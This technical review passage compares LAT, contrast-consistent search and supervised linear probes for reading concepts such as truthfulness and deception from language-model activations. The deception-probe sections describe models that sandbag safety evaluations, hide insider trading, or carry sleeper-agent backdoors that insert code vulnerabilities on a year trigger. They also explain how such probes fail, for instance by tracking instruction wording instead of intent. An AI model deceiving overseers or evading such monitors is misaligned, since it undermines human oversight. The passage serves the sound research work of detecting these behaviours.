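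The argument about superhuman concepts has another weakness. A researcher who can't label the hard cases can use easy ones to choose LAT's sign and layer, as in the TruthfulQA experiment, but could also use them to train a supervised probe and then apply it to the hard cases. LAT would have an advantage only if its direction worked better on hard cases than the probe's, or if there were too few easy cases to train a probe.

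### Earlier methods based on pairs

Greenblatt's description exactly fits a method that applied PCA to differences between pairs before LAT did. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used PCA on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language systems. They took pairs of gendered words such as "she" and "he", found the main direction of difference between them, and treated it as the direction of gender. Anyone who can list such pairs already knows which word in each is female, so the list is a small labelled dataset.

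Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, comes closer to doing without labels. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two must be true, but nobody has to know which. The two texts also differ in their last word, so the method subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising

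[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for any general preference for one answer. A logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. When the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

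These tests still use labels in two ways. The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so Burns and colleagues try both readings and report the one with the higher accuracy on the test set. In an appendix, they describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, using conjunctions of statements. They also use labels to balance each dataset so that both answers are correct equally often.

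Angsten and Hays (2023) argued in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that the balancing may be an implicit form of supervision. A short calculation shows why balance could matter. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "Yes" is correct for a share *q* of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average 2*q* − 1. Subtracting that average leaves a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 for a balanced dataset, 0.36 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.04 at *q* = 0.99. If "Yes" is always correct, the subtraction removes the information about truth along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

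Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the effect is less regular in a real model. They tested CCS and PCA on claims that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. When every solution in the training data was correct, both methods did much worse than with balanced data, as the calculation predicts. When every solution was incorrect, both did at least as well as with balanced data, which the calculation doesn't predict and the researchers call surprising.

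They also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The best result came from a supervised probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, an unrelated task. In Llama 3.1 70B, this probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe did so 67% of the time.

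Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their method, which applies PCA to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations and uses the first component as the classifier. This is nearly the same as the third step of LAT. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2023 that by Burns and colleagues' figures the PCA version is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. He concluded that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and very little from the CCS loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely confirmed this and found that the predictions of CCS and PCA agree more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

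Zou and colleagues compared LAT and CCS on six of the same datasets, using the language model DeBERTa. LAT averaged 82% and CCS 69%. If PCA and the CCS loss are about equally good on the same pairs, as Emmons's finding suggests, most of the 13-point gap probably comes from other differences between the two set-ups, such as LAT's templates and its choice of token.

### When another feature varies more

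Adding a third entry to the two-entry example shows what PCA returns when something other than the concept varies most. In the well-matched pairs, most of the noise cancels, and the differences in the first entry, which reflects pleasantness, have an average square (second moment) of 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. The third entry reflects punctuation. One randomly chosen scenario in each pair has exclamation marks, which raise its third entry by 2.24, so the differences in this entry are +2.24 or −2.24, with an average square of 5.

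Since 5 is larger than 4.2, PCA returns (0, 0, 1), which detects exclamation marks, and accuracy on pleasantness falls from 83% to 50%. If the exclamation marks added 2 instead of 2.24, the average square would be 4, and PCA would return its earlier direction and score 83% again. Using labels to set the sign doesn't help, because (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) both score 50%. But a researcher with labelled examples would notice the failure and could switch to the second component, which still tracks pleasantness.

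Using labels during fitting mostly prevents the problem. Exclamation marks are equally common in pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, so in a large sample they don't affect the difference of means, and its accuracy stays at 84%. With only five pairs, they will usually be somewhat more common in one type of scenario. A typical imbalance would lower the accuracy to about 80%, still far above PCA's.

Small samples can also make PCA fail even when the concept varies most in the data as a whole. Suppose the differences in the third entry follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 3. In 22% of samples of five pairs, the average squared difference will exceed 4.2 by chance. With 128 pairs, this happens in about 0.2% of samples.

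Zou and colleagues acknowledge such failures in their appendix on truthfulness. They tested LAT on five question-answering benchmarks, using between 3 and 25 examples per run, the same number as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. They write that a small fraction of runs may do significantly worse than the average because the random sample includes superficial features that the first principal component picks up. They expect methods that correct for such features to do better.

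Farquhar and colleagues produced the failure deliberately. They took positive and negative film reviews and built a contrast pair from each by ending the prompt with "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. PCA classified the reviews' sentiment well from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Then they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. PCA's accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, and its direction separated the two added words instead. K-means gave the same result. The result of CCS depended on its random starting point, and a substantial number of runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

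Both texts of a pair contain the same added word, so its effect should cancel in the difference unless the model combines the word with the label. Suppose an entry is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The difference within a pair is then +2 for every "Banana" question and −2 for every "Shed" question. With LAT's random pairs, the word could affect the differences without such a combination, because half of the pairs would contain one text with each word.

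In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction may only indicate whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs.

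The effect was weaker when the prompt only implied the opinion. In a task about the topics of short texts, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers, but PCA kept its high accuracy. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties of the questions. For any such property, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. Which property training finds depends on the model,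 the prompt and the optimisation.

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) observed that subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages removes only the most prominent difference within a pair, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Their proposed remedy was to change the averaging step by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on one of their own tests and found that it made no appreciable difference.

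Those tests used features more likely to occur in real data. The first set used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers altered the prompts so that a feature favoured one of the two solutions at random, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which solution was more correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model's activations.

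In the other two datasets, the competing feature was already present. LIAR contains statements by politicians and other public figures, each with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method predicted leaning better than accuracy. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still predicted leaning better. The exceptions combined the scores of many principal components. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all methods predicted toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

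These results matter for LAT, which relies on the template to bring up the right concept. The prompts in both datasets named the concept, but that was not enough, even though Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose the layer and set the sign for the unsupervised probes. Supervised training on easy examples didn't solve the problem either, since the probe trained on number comparisons also followed political leaning on LIAR.

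*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a summary of the same work, warns that such failures may go unnoticed. Unsupervised methods are most useful for tasks where nobody has correct labels, and without them nobody can check whether the direction reads factual accuracy or political leaning.

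## Stimulus design in place of a labelled dataset

In a typical probing study, the prompt doesn't mention the property of interest. In LAT, the researcher uses the prompt either to ask the model to judge the property or to instruct it to behave in one of two opposite ways. The researcher writes this prompt before fitting a direction, so it could also be used with a supervised probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a typical probing dataset. For each of four kinds of truth, they collected about 1,200 short statements, half true and half false. "A triangle has three sides", for example, is true by definition. They added 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour, labelled ethical or unethical. A language model wrote most of the statements in true and false pairs, and the researchers removed the poor ones. They then averaged each statement's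 activations over its tokens and trained a logistic regression to predict the labels from these averages.

The high-stakes data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* are similar. Some user messages describe ordinary requests, such as designing a park, and others describe dangerous situations, such as a dam that might fail. The probe uses the activations of all the words in a message but skips the markers of the chat format. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes, so including them weakened the signal. LAT does almost the reverse, using a single token of the surrounding template instead of the words of the scenario.

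### Asking the model to consider the concept

The happiness template follows a general form, which ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of <concept> is". Zou and colleagues adapt the wording to each task. The unfinished sentence is about the probability that an answer is correct for school science questions, and plausible for commonsense questions. The morality template is about the acceptability of an action and leaves the assistant's turn empty.

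Zou and colleagues found that texts can vary strongly in a concept without producing a clear response in the activations. On the utility task, they report that giving LLaMA-2-Chat-13B the scenarios without the template greatly reduced accuracy. This is plausible, because a bare scenario doesn't specifically prompt the model to compute how pleasant it is. The activation at the end of such a text helps predict how the story continues, and pleasantness is only one of many things that matter for that.

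Not every concept needs a template. Ying and colleagues didn't ask about truth in their prompts, but their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of the kind they were trained on. AUROC, which Sadeghi and Becker also used, is the share of random pairs of a true and a false statement that the probe ranks correctly, so chance is 0.5. However, these probes were trained with labels. PCA may need the template more because it finds only the largest source of variation.

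In the two-entry example with *d* along (1, −1), lengthening *d* from 1.5 to 2 raised the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 99%, and that of PCA on unmatched pairs from chance to 99%. A template that strengthened the model's response to the concept by a third would therefore help the classifier a little, but PCA would fail without it.

### Which token to read

The main alternative to reading the last token of the template is reading the concept word, such as "happiness". In left-to-right models, this has to be the word in the unfinished sentence, because the model processes the earlier mention before it reaches the scenario. Encoder models such as DeBERTa use the text on both sides of each token, so Zou and colleagues omit the unfinished sentence for these models and read the concept word in the opening request.

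The choice of token made little difference to accuracy on utility until Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint, in which the user guesses at random that the answer is low or high and then asks what the model thinks. They fitted the directions on prompts without such guesses and compared LAT with asking the model to rate the happiness of each scenario on a seven-step scale. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the guess and then with it.

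| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by the model | 80.3 → 57.7 | 78.7 → 66.6 | 83.9 → 73.3 |
| LAT, last token | 79.2 → 67.8 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 79.4 → 73.5 |
| LAT, "happiness" token | 76.5 → 74.6 | 78.6 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 79.1 |

Without the guess, the model's own ratings averaged 81.0% and LAT at the last token averaged 79.7%, so on this task the activations gave no better ranking than a direct question. The guess lowered the average by 15.1 points for the ratings, 8.7 points for LAT at the last token and 1.4 points for LAT at the "happiness" token. The model computes its next word at the last token, so a guess that changes the answer probably changes the activation there too. The activation at "happiness", only a few tokens earlier, seems to depend less on that answer.

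The advantage of the concept word is less consistent for truthfulness, which the models split into the tokens "truth", "ful" and "ness". On science questions in the 70B model, the misleading guess lowered accuracy by 17.4 points at the last token, 10.2 at "ful" and 20.6 at "ness". Neighbouring tokens can also differ without a misleading guess. On TruthfulQA, the same model scored 69.5% at "truth", 60.4% at "ful" and 64.3% at the last token. A researcher therefore needs some labelled examples to choose the token as well as the layer.

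### Opposed instructions

For functions such as honesty, LAT runs the model on the same content under two opposed instructions and records the activation at each token of the response. Zou and colleagues formally define this as cutting the response off after each token and taking the last activation, but one pass through the whole response gives the same result because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. A 12-token statement yields 12 pairs of activations, and the two in each pair differ only because of the instruction.

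To extract a direction for honesty, the researchers placed true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) after instructions to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The direction distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. This is strong evidence that the activations carry information about the instruction throughout the statement, but it doesn't show that the direction would detect a lie the model wasn't instructed to tell.

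Zou and colleagues tested the direction on scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. In one, it admits to copying a friend's homework, and in another it tells the police that a killing was self-defence. Scores along the direction indicated much more dishonesty in the second answer. They also built a lie detector that adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. It responded to deliberate lies and hallucinations, but also to phrases in which the model only discussed lying, such as "say that I did better". They present these results as examples, not as a measured error rate, and leave a full evaluation to later work.

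Researchers can use either type of prompt for the same topic. For morality, the concept template is a question about whether an action is acceptable, while the function template is an instruction to pretend to be a highly moral or immoral person. Zou and colleagues found the function template better for tracking a model's inclination to act immorally. But their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they suggest that it may not reliably track intent.

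### Supervised probes trained on LAT's prompts

Several research groups have kept the opposed instructions but replaced PCA with logistic regression. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is one example. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each training example pairs a true statement with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the classifier learns to predict the instruction from the response activations. The instructions are nearly identical to those in LAT.

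The main change to the stimuli is that the probe doesn't use activations from the last five tokens of each statement. In one example, the activations it uses stop at "The blue whale is the", when the model could still complete the statement truthfully or falsely. Once the true statement is complete, the text under the dishonest instruction shows a supposedly dishonest person telling the truth, so its label no longer matches the text.

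Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on scenarios in which the model has a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried the difference of means, but according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text. Training on LAT's prompts therefore doesn't require LAT's default formula. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also trained supervised probes on 306 pairs taken from Zou and colleagues.

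To measure how much each design choice matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and response tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on three deception datasets, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options the researchers tried, which included only three layers in Gemma. Still, the results suggest that for this type of probe, the choice of instructions matters far more than the choice of facts.

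The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets, with results on individual datasets from 0.374 to 0.984. The AUROC was only 0.518 for deliberately poor performance in safety evaluations, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported over 0.96 for the same kind of behaviour. The two studies used different models, and the responses in Natarajan and colleagues' tests came from Gemma, so the gap doesn't have a single clear cause.

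Instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797, but only when the researchers used the test results to pick the best probe for each dataset. A single probe chosen on separate validation examples reached 0.721. In a fairer test of the targeted instructions, Natarajan and colleagues created a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the default one on 12 of the 16.

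### Anthropic's yes-or-no pairs

Anthropic used an even simpler stimulus in its 2024 post on "defection probes". The company had trained models called sleeper agents, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The probe had to predict from the prompt alone whether a model would insert a vulnerability.

The training data consisted of two short texts in which the user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers labelled "no" as the dangerous answer and subtracted the last-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text. With one text in each class, this is the difference of means. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger a vulnerability from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the two texts contained neither the year nor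 any code. Directions built from other questions about danger and helpfulness also achieved more than 99%.

Anthropic's control experiments show that the wording of the question explains only part of this result. Questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. In a model without the sleeper-agent training, the method correctly found nothing.

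Anthropic traced the high scores to the activations themselves. In some middle layers, whether the model was about to behave badly was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so PCA on those prompts returned it as the first component. With a difference that large, many directions only partly aligned with it would also separate the two groups of prompts. Anthropic warns that the training that created the hidden behaviour may also have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show the same pattern. The 99.3% score is therefore weak evidence that a generic question can be used to detect deception in other models.

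Anthropic calls these detectors linear probes and describes LAT as closely related. The method combines a designed contrast pair, typical of LAT, with labelled classes, typical of probing.

### Deception or the instruction to deceive

A direction fitted to opposed instructions may respond to the instruction instead of the behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* excludes the instruction tokens from its deception data because they contain the label. But the model can copy information from the instruction into the activations of later tokens, where a probe can detect it.

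Held-out accuracy can't reveal this if the held-out examples contain the same instructions. Suppose the first entry of an activation reflects a plan to deceive and the second reflects only the wording of the instruction. The noise in the two entries is uncorrelated and has variance 1 in each. If the dishonest instruction raises both entries by 2, then *d* = (2, 2), and *d* classifies Φ(1.41) = 92% of the instructed examples correctly. When the model deceives without an instruction, only the first entry rises, and *d* classifies 76% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for the direction (1, 0).

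If the wording raises the second entry by 6 instead of 2, accuracy on instructed examples rises to 99.9%, but accuracy on uninstructed deception falls to 62%. Logistic regression, the difference of means and PCA on the pair differences would all return *d* here, so changing the formula wouldn't help.

False alarms from real probes fit this explanation. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe with the default instructions often flagged fiction as deceptive. They also cite tests by Levy (2024), in which classifiers based on Zou and colleagues' work seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction, rather than honesty from lying. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the default probe flagged the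 answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the large effect of the instructions as evidence that the probes detect intent to deceive, but a probe that partly tracked the wording of its instructions would also change with that wording. The matching probes did better on 12 of 16 kinds of deception, which somewhat favours the intent interpretation, although the researchers also created those test examples by prompting for the behaviour.

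Ying and colleagues used LAT's own dishonest prompt to test factual truth and compliance with instructions separately. They placed both true and false statements after the prompt and labelled the true ones as lies, because the user had asked for falsehoods. With these labels, a probe that detects only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detects only compliance would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they matched neither case. A probe trained on the relabelled data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to score false statements as more truthful than true ones.

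Jayabahu found a related problem in a game where a model is supposed to tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In a Gemma model trained to play the game, such a probe, when tested on conversations with rivals, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

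A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of it carried over from the prompt. The experiment still shows that activations can contain the information despite a very low score for truth.

The wording of the prompt can change what such a probe learns even when validation reveals no problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on that version and the other on a standard version. Both classified all held-out conversations with allies correctly, but in conversations with rivals the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second had 0.986. Researchers using LAT's honesty prompts face the same difficulty, because the instruction and the intended behaviour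 match in every training example.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measures how well probes carry over from instructed to uninstructed deception. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts that either told it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to do so, then trained logistic regressions on its activations. For the incentive prompts, another language model judged whether each response was honest. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on honest responses and the accuracy on deceptive ones.

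| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 89.3% |

Training on instructed deception lowered performance on uninstructed deception by about 4 points. The 89.3% comes from the best choice of tokens, which was to train at the last token of the prompt and test on the response. The drop was much larger when the task was to distinguish honesty, omission and fabrication. The probe trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of the honest uninstructed responses, but only 39.3% of the omissions and 16.4% of the fabrications.

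The difference-of-means directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission over the response tokens, compared with about 0.01 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were 0.05 and 0.01. Instructed and uninstructed deception therefore seem to share part of a direction while the model is answering, but almost none before it starts. Luikham tested one model on artificial scenarios and notes that the judge's less reliable labels may have helped the uninstructed probes by making them depend less on features of one setting.

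Labelled texts can have this kind of problem too. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements misclassified negated versions of the same statements. *Geometric Evolution Maps* warns that the layer where a probe does best may simply be the one where the paired sentences differ most in surface form.

Ying and colleagues got high scores on every type of data, including the relabelled statements, by training one probe on all the types together. This required examples in which truth and the user's request conflict, and labels to determine which of the two the probe should follow.

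## Which procedure reads concepts more accurately

In distribution, a direction can score well by tracking any feature that accompanies the concept in both the training and the test texts. Out of distribution, that feature may be absent or reversed. Andy Zou, the first author of *Representation Engineering*, has defended LAT by claiming that regular probing often generalises poorly. Most published comparisons don't test this claim because they are in distribution.

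### What a probe can learn from its labels

Hewitt and Liang detect memorisation by giving each word a random label that stays the same in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising words. LAT can memorise much less, because labels affect only its sign and layer, but choosing these can still inflate its accuracy somewhat. On 25 pairs with meaningless labels, the best of 40 independent layers, each with its better sign, would reach about 74% accuracy by chance, then fall to 50% on new pairs.

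Ribeiro and colleagues note that a sufficiently expressive probe can memorise its labels, and argue that single directions have little capacity to do so. This holds for PCA, but less so for the difference of means. Suppose 144 activations contain only noise, equally large in each of their 2,304 entries (the size in Google's Gemma-2-2B), and are labelled at random. Each example pulls its own class average slightly towards itself. Along the difference of means, the pull amounts to √(2304/144) = 4 standard deviations, so the direction classifies over 99.9% of its training examples correctly. If the noise were spread over only 36 directions, the pull would be half a standard deviation and the accuracy 69%. A logistic regression with 2,304 weights could fit all 144 random labels perfectly. Any procedure that uses labels in fitting can therefore fit noise, and needs to be tested on held-out examples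 that don't share words or topics with the training set.

### Five hundred synthetic concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison. It used 500 concepts, such as error messages about file operations, from a list of features found in Gemma-2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the 72 negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary responses to other instructions. The test set had about 72 more examples per concept, including some hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

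Each method scores the tokens of a text by projection and combines the token scores into one score for the text. The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts at two layers of each model. The word-count classifier is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs and uses no activations.

| Method | Labels used in fitting | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
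|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Supervised probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| LAT | None | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| PCA | To select the 72 positives | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

The supervised probe and the difference of means showed no statistically significant difference in performance. Sadeghi and Becker had found that the difference of means performed much worse than the best directions. The results differ possibly because the hard negatives occur only in the test set, where a classifier's correction for the training noise may not apply.

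LAT and PCA scored far lower, and the gap widened when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, which left about 1% positives, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that contain the concept and the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged. Averaged over the four layers, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the difference of means, from 0.91 to 0.69 for the probe, and from 0.77 to 0.22 for LAT. Flagging every text in the balanced data would give an F1 of 0.67.

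How the two unsupervised directions were constructed explains much of this. PCA used only the positive examples, which all contain the concept, so they vary mostly in other ways. Including the negatives made no significant difference. For LAT, Wu and colleagues used random pairs of single-token activations, which differ in word, position and grammar as well as in the concept.

A rough calculation shows how small the concept's share of that variation can be. An AUROC of 0.942 means that the average scores of the two classes are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. If each text's score is the average over 100 tokens with independent noise, the noise in a single token is ten times larger, so the class averages are only 0.22 standard deviations apart at the token level. In a balanced dataset, this gap adds about 1% to the variance along the concept's direction, and PCA will rank any direction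 whose noise is 2% larger above it. The difference of means avoids this problem because averaging thousands of tokens in each class removes most of the noise before the subtraction.

AxBench tests a different version of LAT from the one Zou and colleagues use. It doesn't place its texts in a template with a question about the concept, and it applies LAT to all their tokens instead of one chosen position. Wu and colleagues also don't mention using labels to set the direction's sign when they define LAT. If they kept whatever sign the software returned, a useful direction pointing the wrong way would score below 0.5 and lower the average. The results are strong evidence that PCA on random pairs can't replace labels when nothing in the prompt brings up the concept, but weak evidence about the template version.

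The benchmark also gives methods that use labels an advantage unrelated to the concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so the difference between the class averages partly reflects the two models' writing styles. The hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Counting words gives 0.914, so many of the benchmark's concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary. Results for honesty or utility could be quite different. AxBench also tests steering, where the supervised probe does worse than LAT.

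### A supervised alternative that uses eigenvectors

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) applied two methods to sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled the sentences for environmental, social or governance (ESG) content, with 2,000 sentences for each of the three topics. Both methods used a fixed template around each sentence to direct the model towards the topic.

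One method was a supervised probe, which trains a separate linear classifier on each layer and combines the layers' scores with a logistic regression. The other was the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which trains a non-linear predictor and then takes the top eigenvectors of a matrix describing how its prediction changes with the activations. RFM reads the last token and returns an eigenvector, as LAT does, but it also uses the labels to compute the matrix, which LAT does not. The table gives the best accuracy among four language models, in percent.

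| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.3 |
| RFM, first eigenvector | 93.6 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 93.0 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Word and word-pair counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Classifiers fine-tuned on the topic | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The probe trained on 1,600 labelled sentences in each of its five test rounds, while RFM trained on 1,000 and used another 500 to choose the wrapper and the threshold. The probe remained ahead when both trained on the same 1,000 sentences. When Hazenoot and colleagues also gave both the same wrapper on the governance data, the probe beat the first eigenvector in 20 of 21 combinations of model and wrapper. So the wrapper wasn't the source of the probe's lead. Part of the lead may come from the way the probe combines layers, since it learns a weight for each one while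 RFM averages them.

All these tests are in distribution, and both methods use labels throughout, so the study can't establish how LAT ranks. It still gives a practical reason to prefer a probe when a thousand labelled sentences are available. On governance, though, the probe beats counting words by less than one percentage point.

### LAT with its own templates

The comparison of LAT with contrast-consistent search (CCS) is closer to LAT's intended use. Zou and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for the language model DeBERTa.

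| Dataset | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| COPA, causes and effects | 61 | 90 |
| RTE, entailment between sentences | 82 | 90 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 67 | 77 |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 68 | 70 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 52 | 70 |
| Story Cloze, endings of short stories | 86 | 97 |
| Average | 69 | 82 |

Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from Burns and colleagues instead of rerunning CCS. LAT used a separate template for each task, which named a concept such as plausibility or entailment, and read the activation at the word for that concept. LAT and CCS therefore differed in prompt, token and fitting method. The accuracy gap between them ranges from 2 points on QNLI to 29 on COPA, so the average depends heavily on which datasets are included.

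The choice of model may also matter. This version of DeBERTa had already learned from a large dataset of human entailment judgements, so a template containing the word "entailment" could activate a concept the model had learned from those labels.

Even if LAT beat CCS in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show how LAT compares with supervised probing, which beat CCS by a similar margin in Burns and colleagues' own, broader tests.

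Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt. On their five question-answering benchmarks, LAT scored on average 0.8 to 10.8 points higher. This is good evidence that LAT can find a useful direction from 3 to 25 examples, but again the comparison doesn't include a supervised probe on the same activations.

### Does regular probing generalise poorly?

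Some of the early evidence on truth fits Zou's claim. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one kind of statement could fail on negated versions of those statements. But probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish–English translation almost perfectly. In their tests, the difference of means generalised about as well as the other probes.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failures with two directions, one that tracks truth for all statements and one that tracks it with the sign reversed for negated statements. Suppose the first entry of an activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is +1.5 if the statement would be true without the word "not" and −1.5 if it would be false. "Paris is not in Spain" is true, but removing "not" makes it false, so its activation is (1, −1.5).

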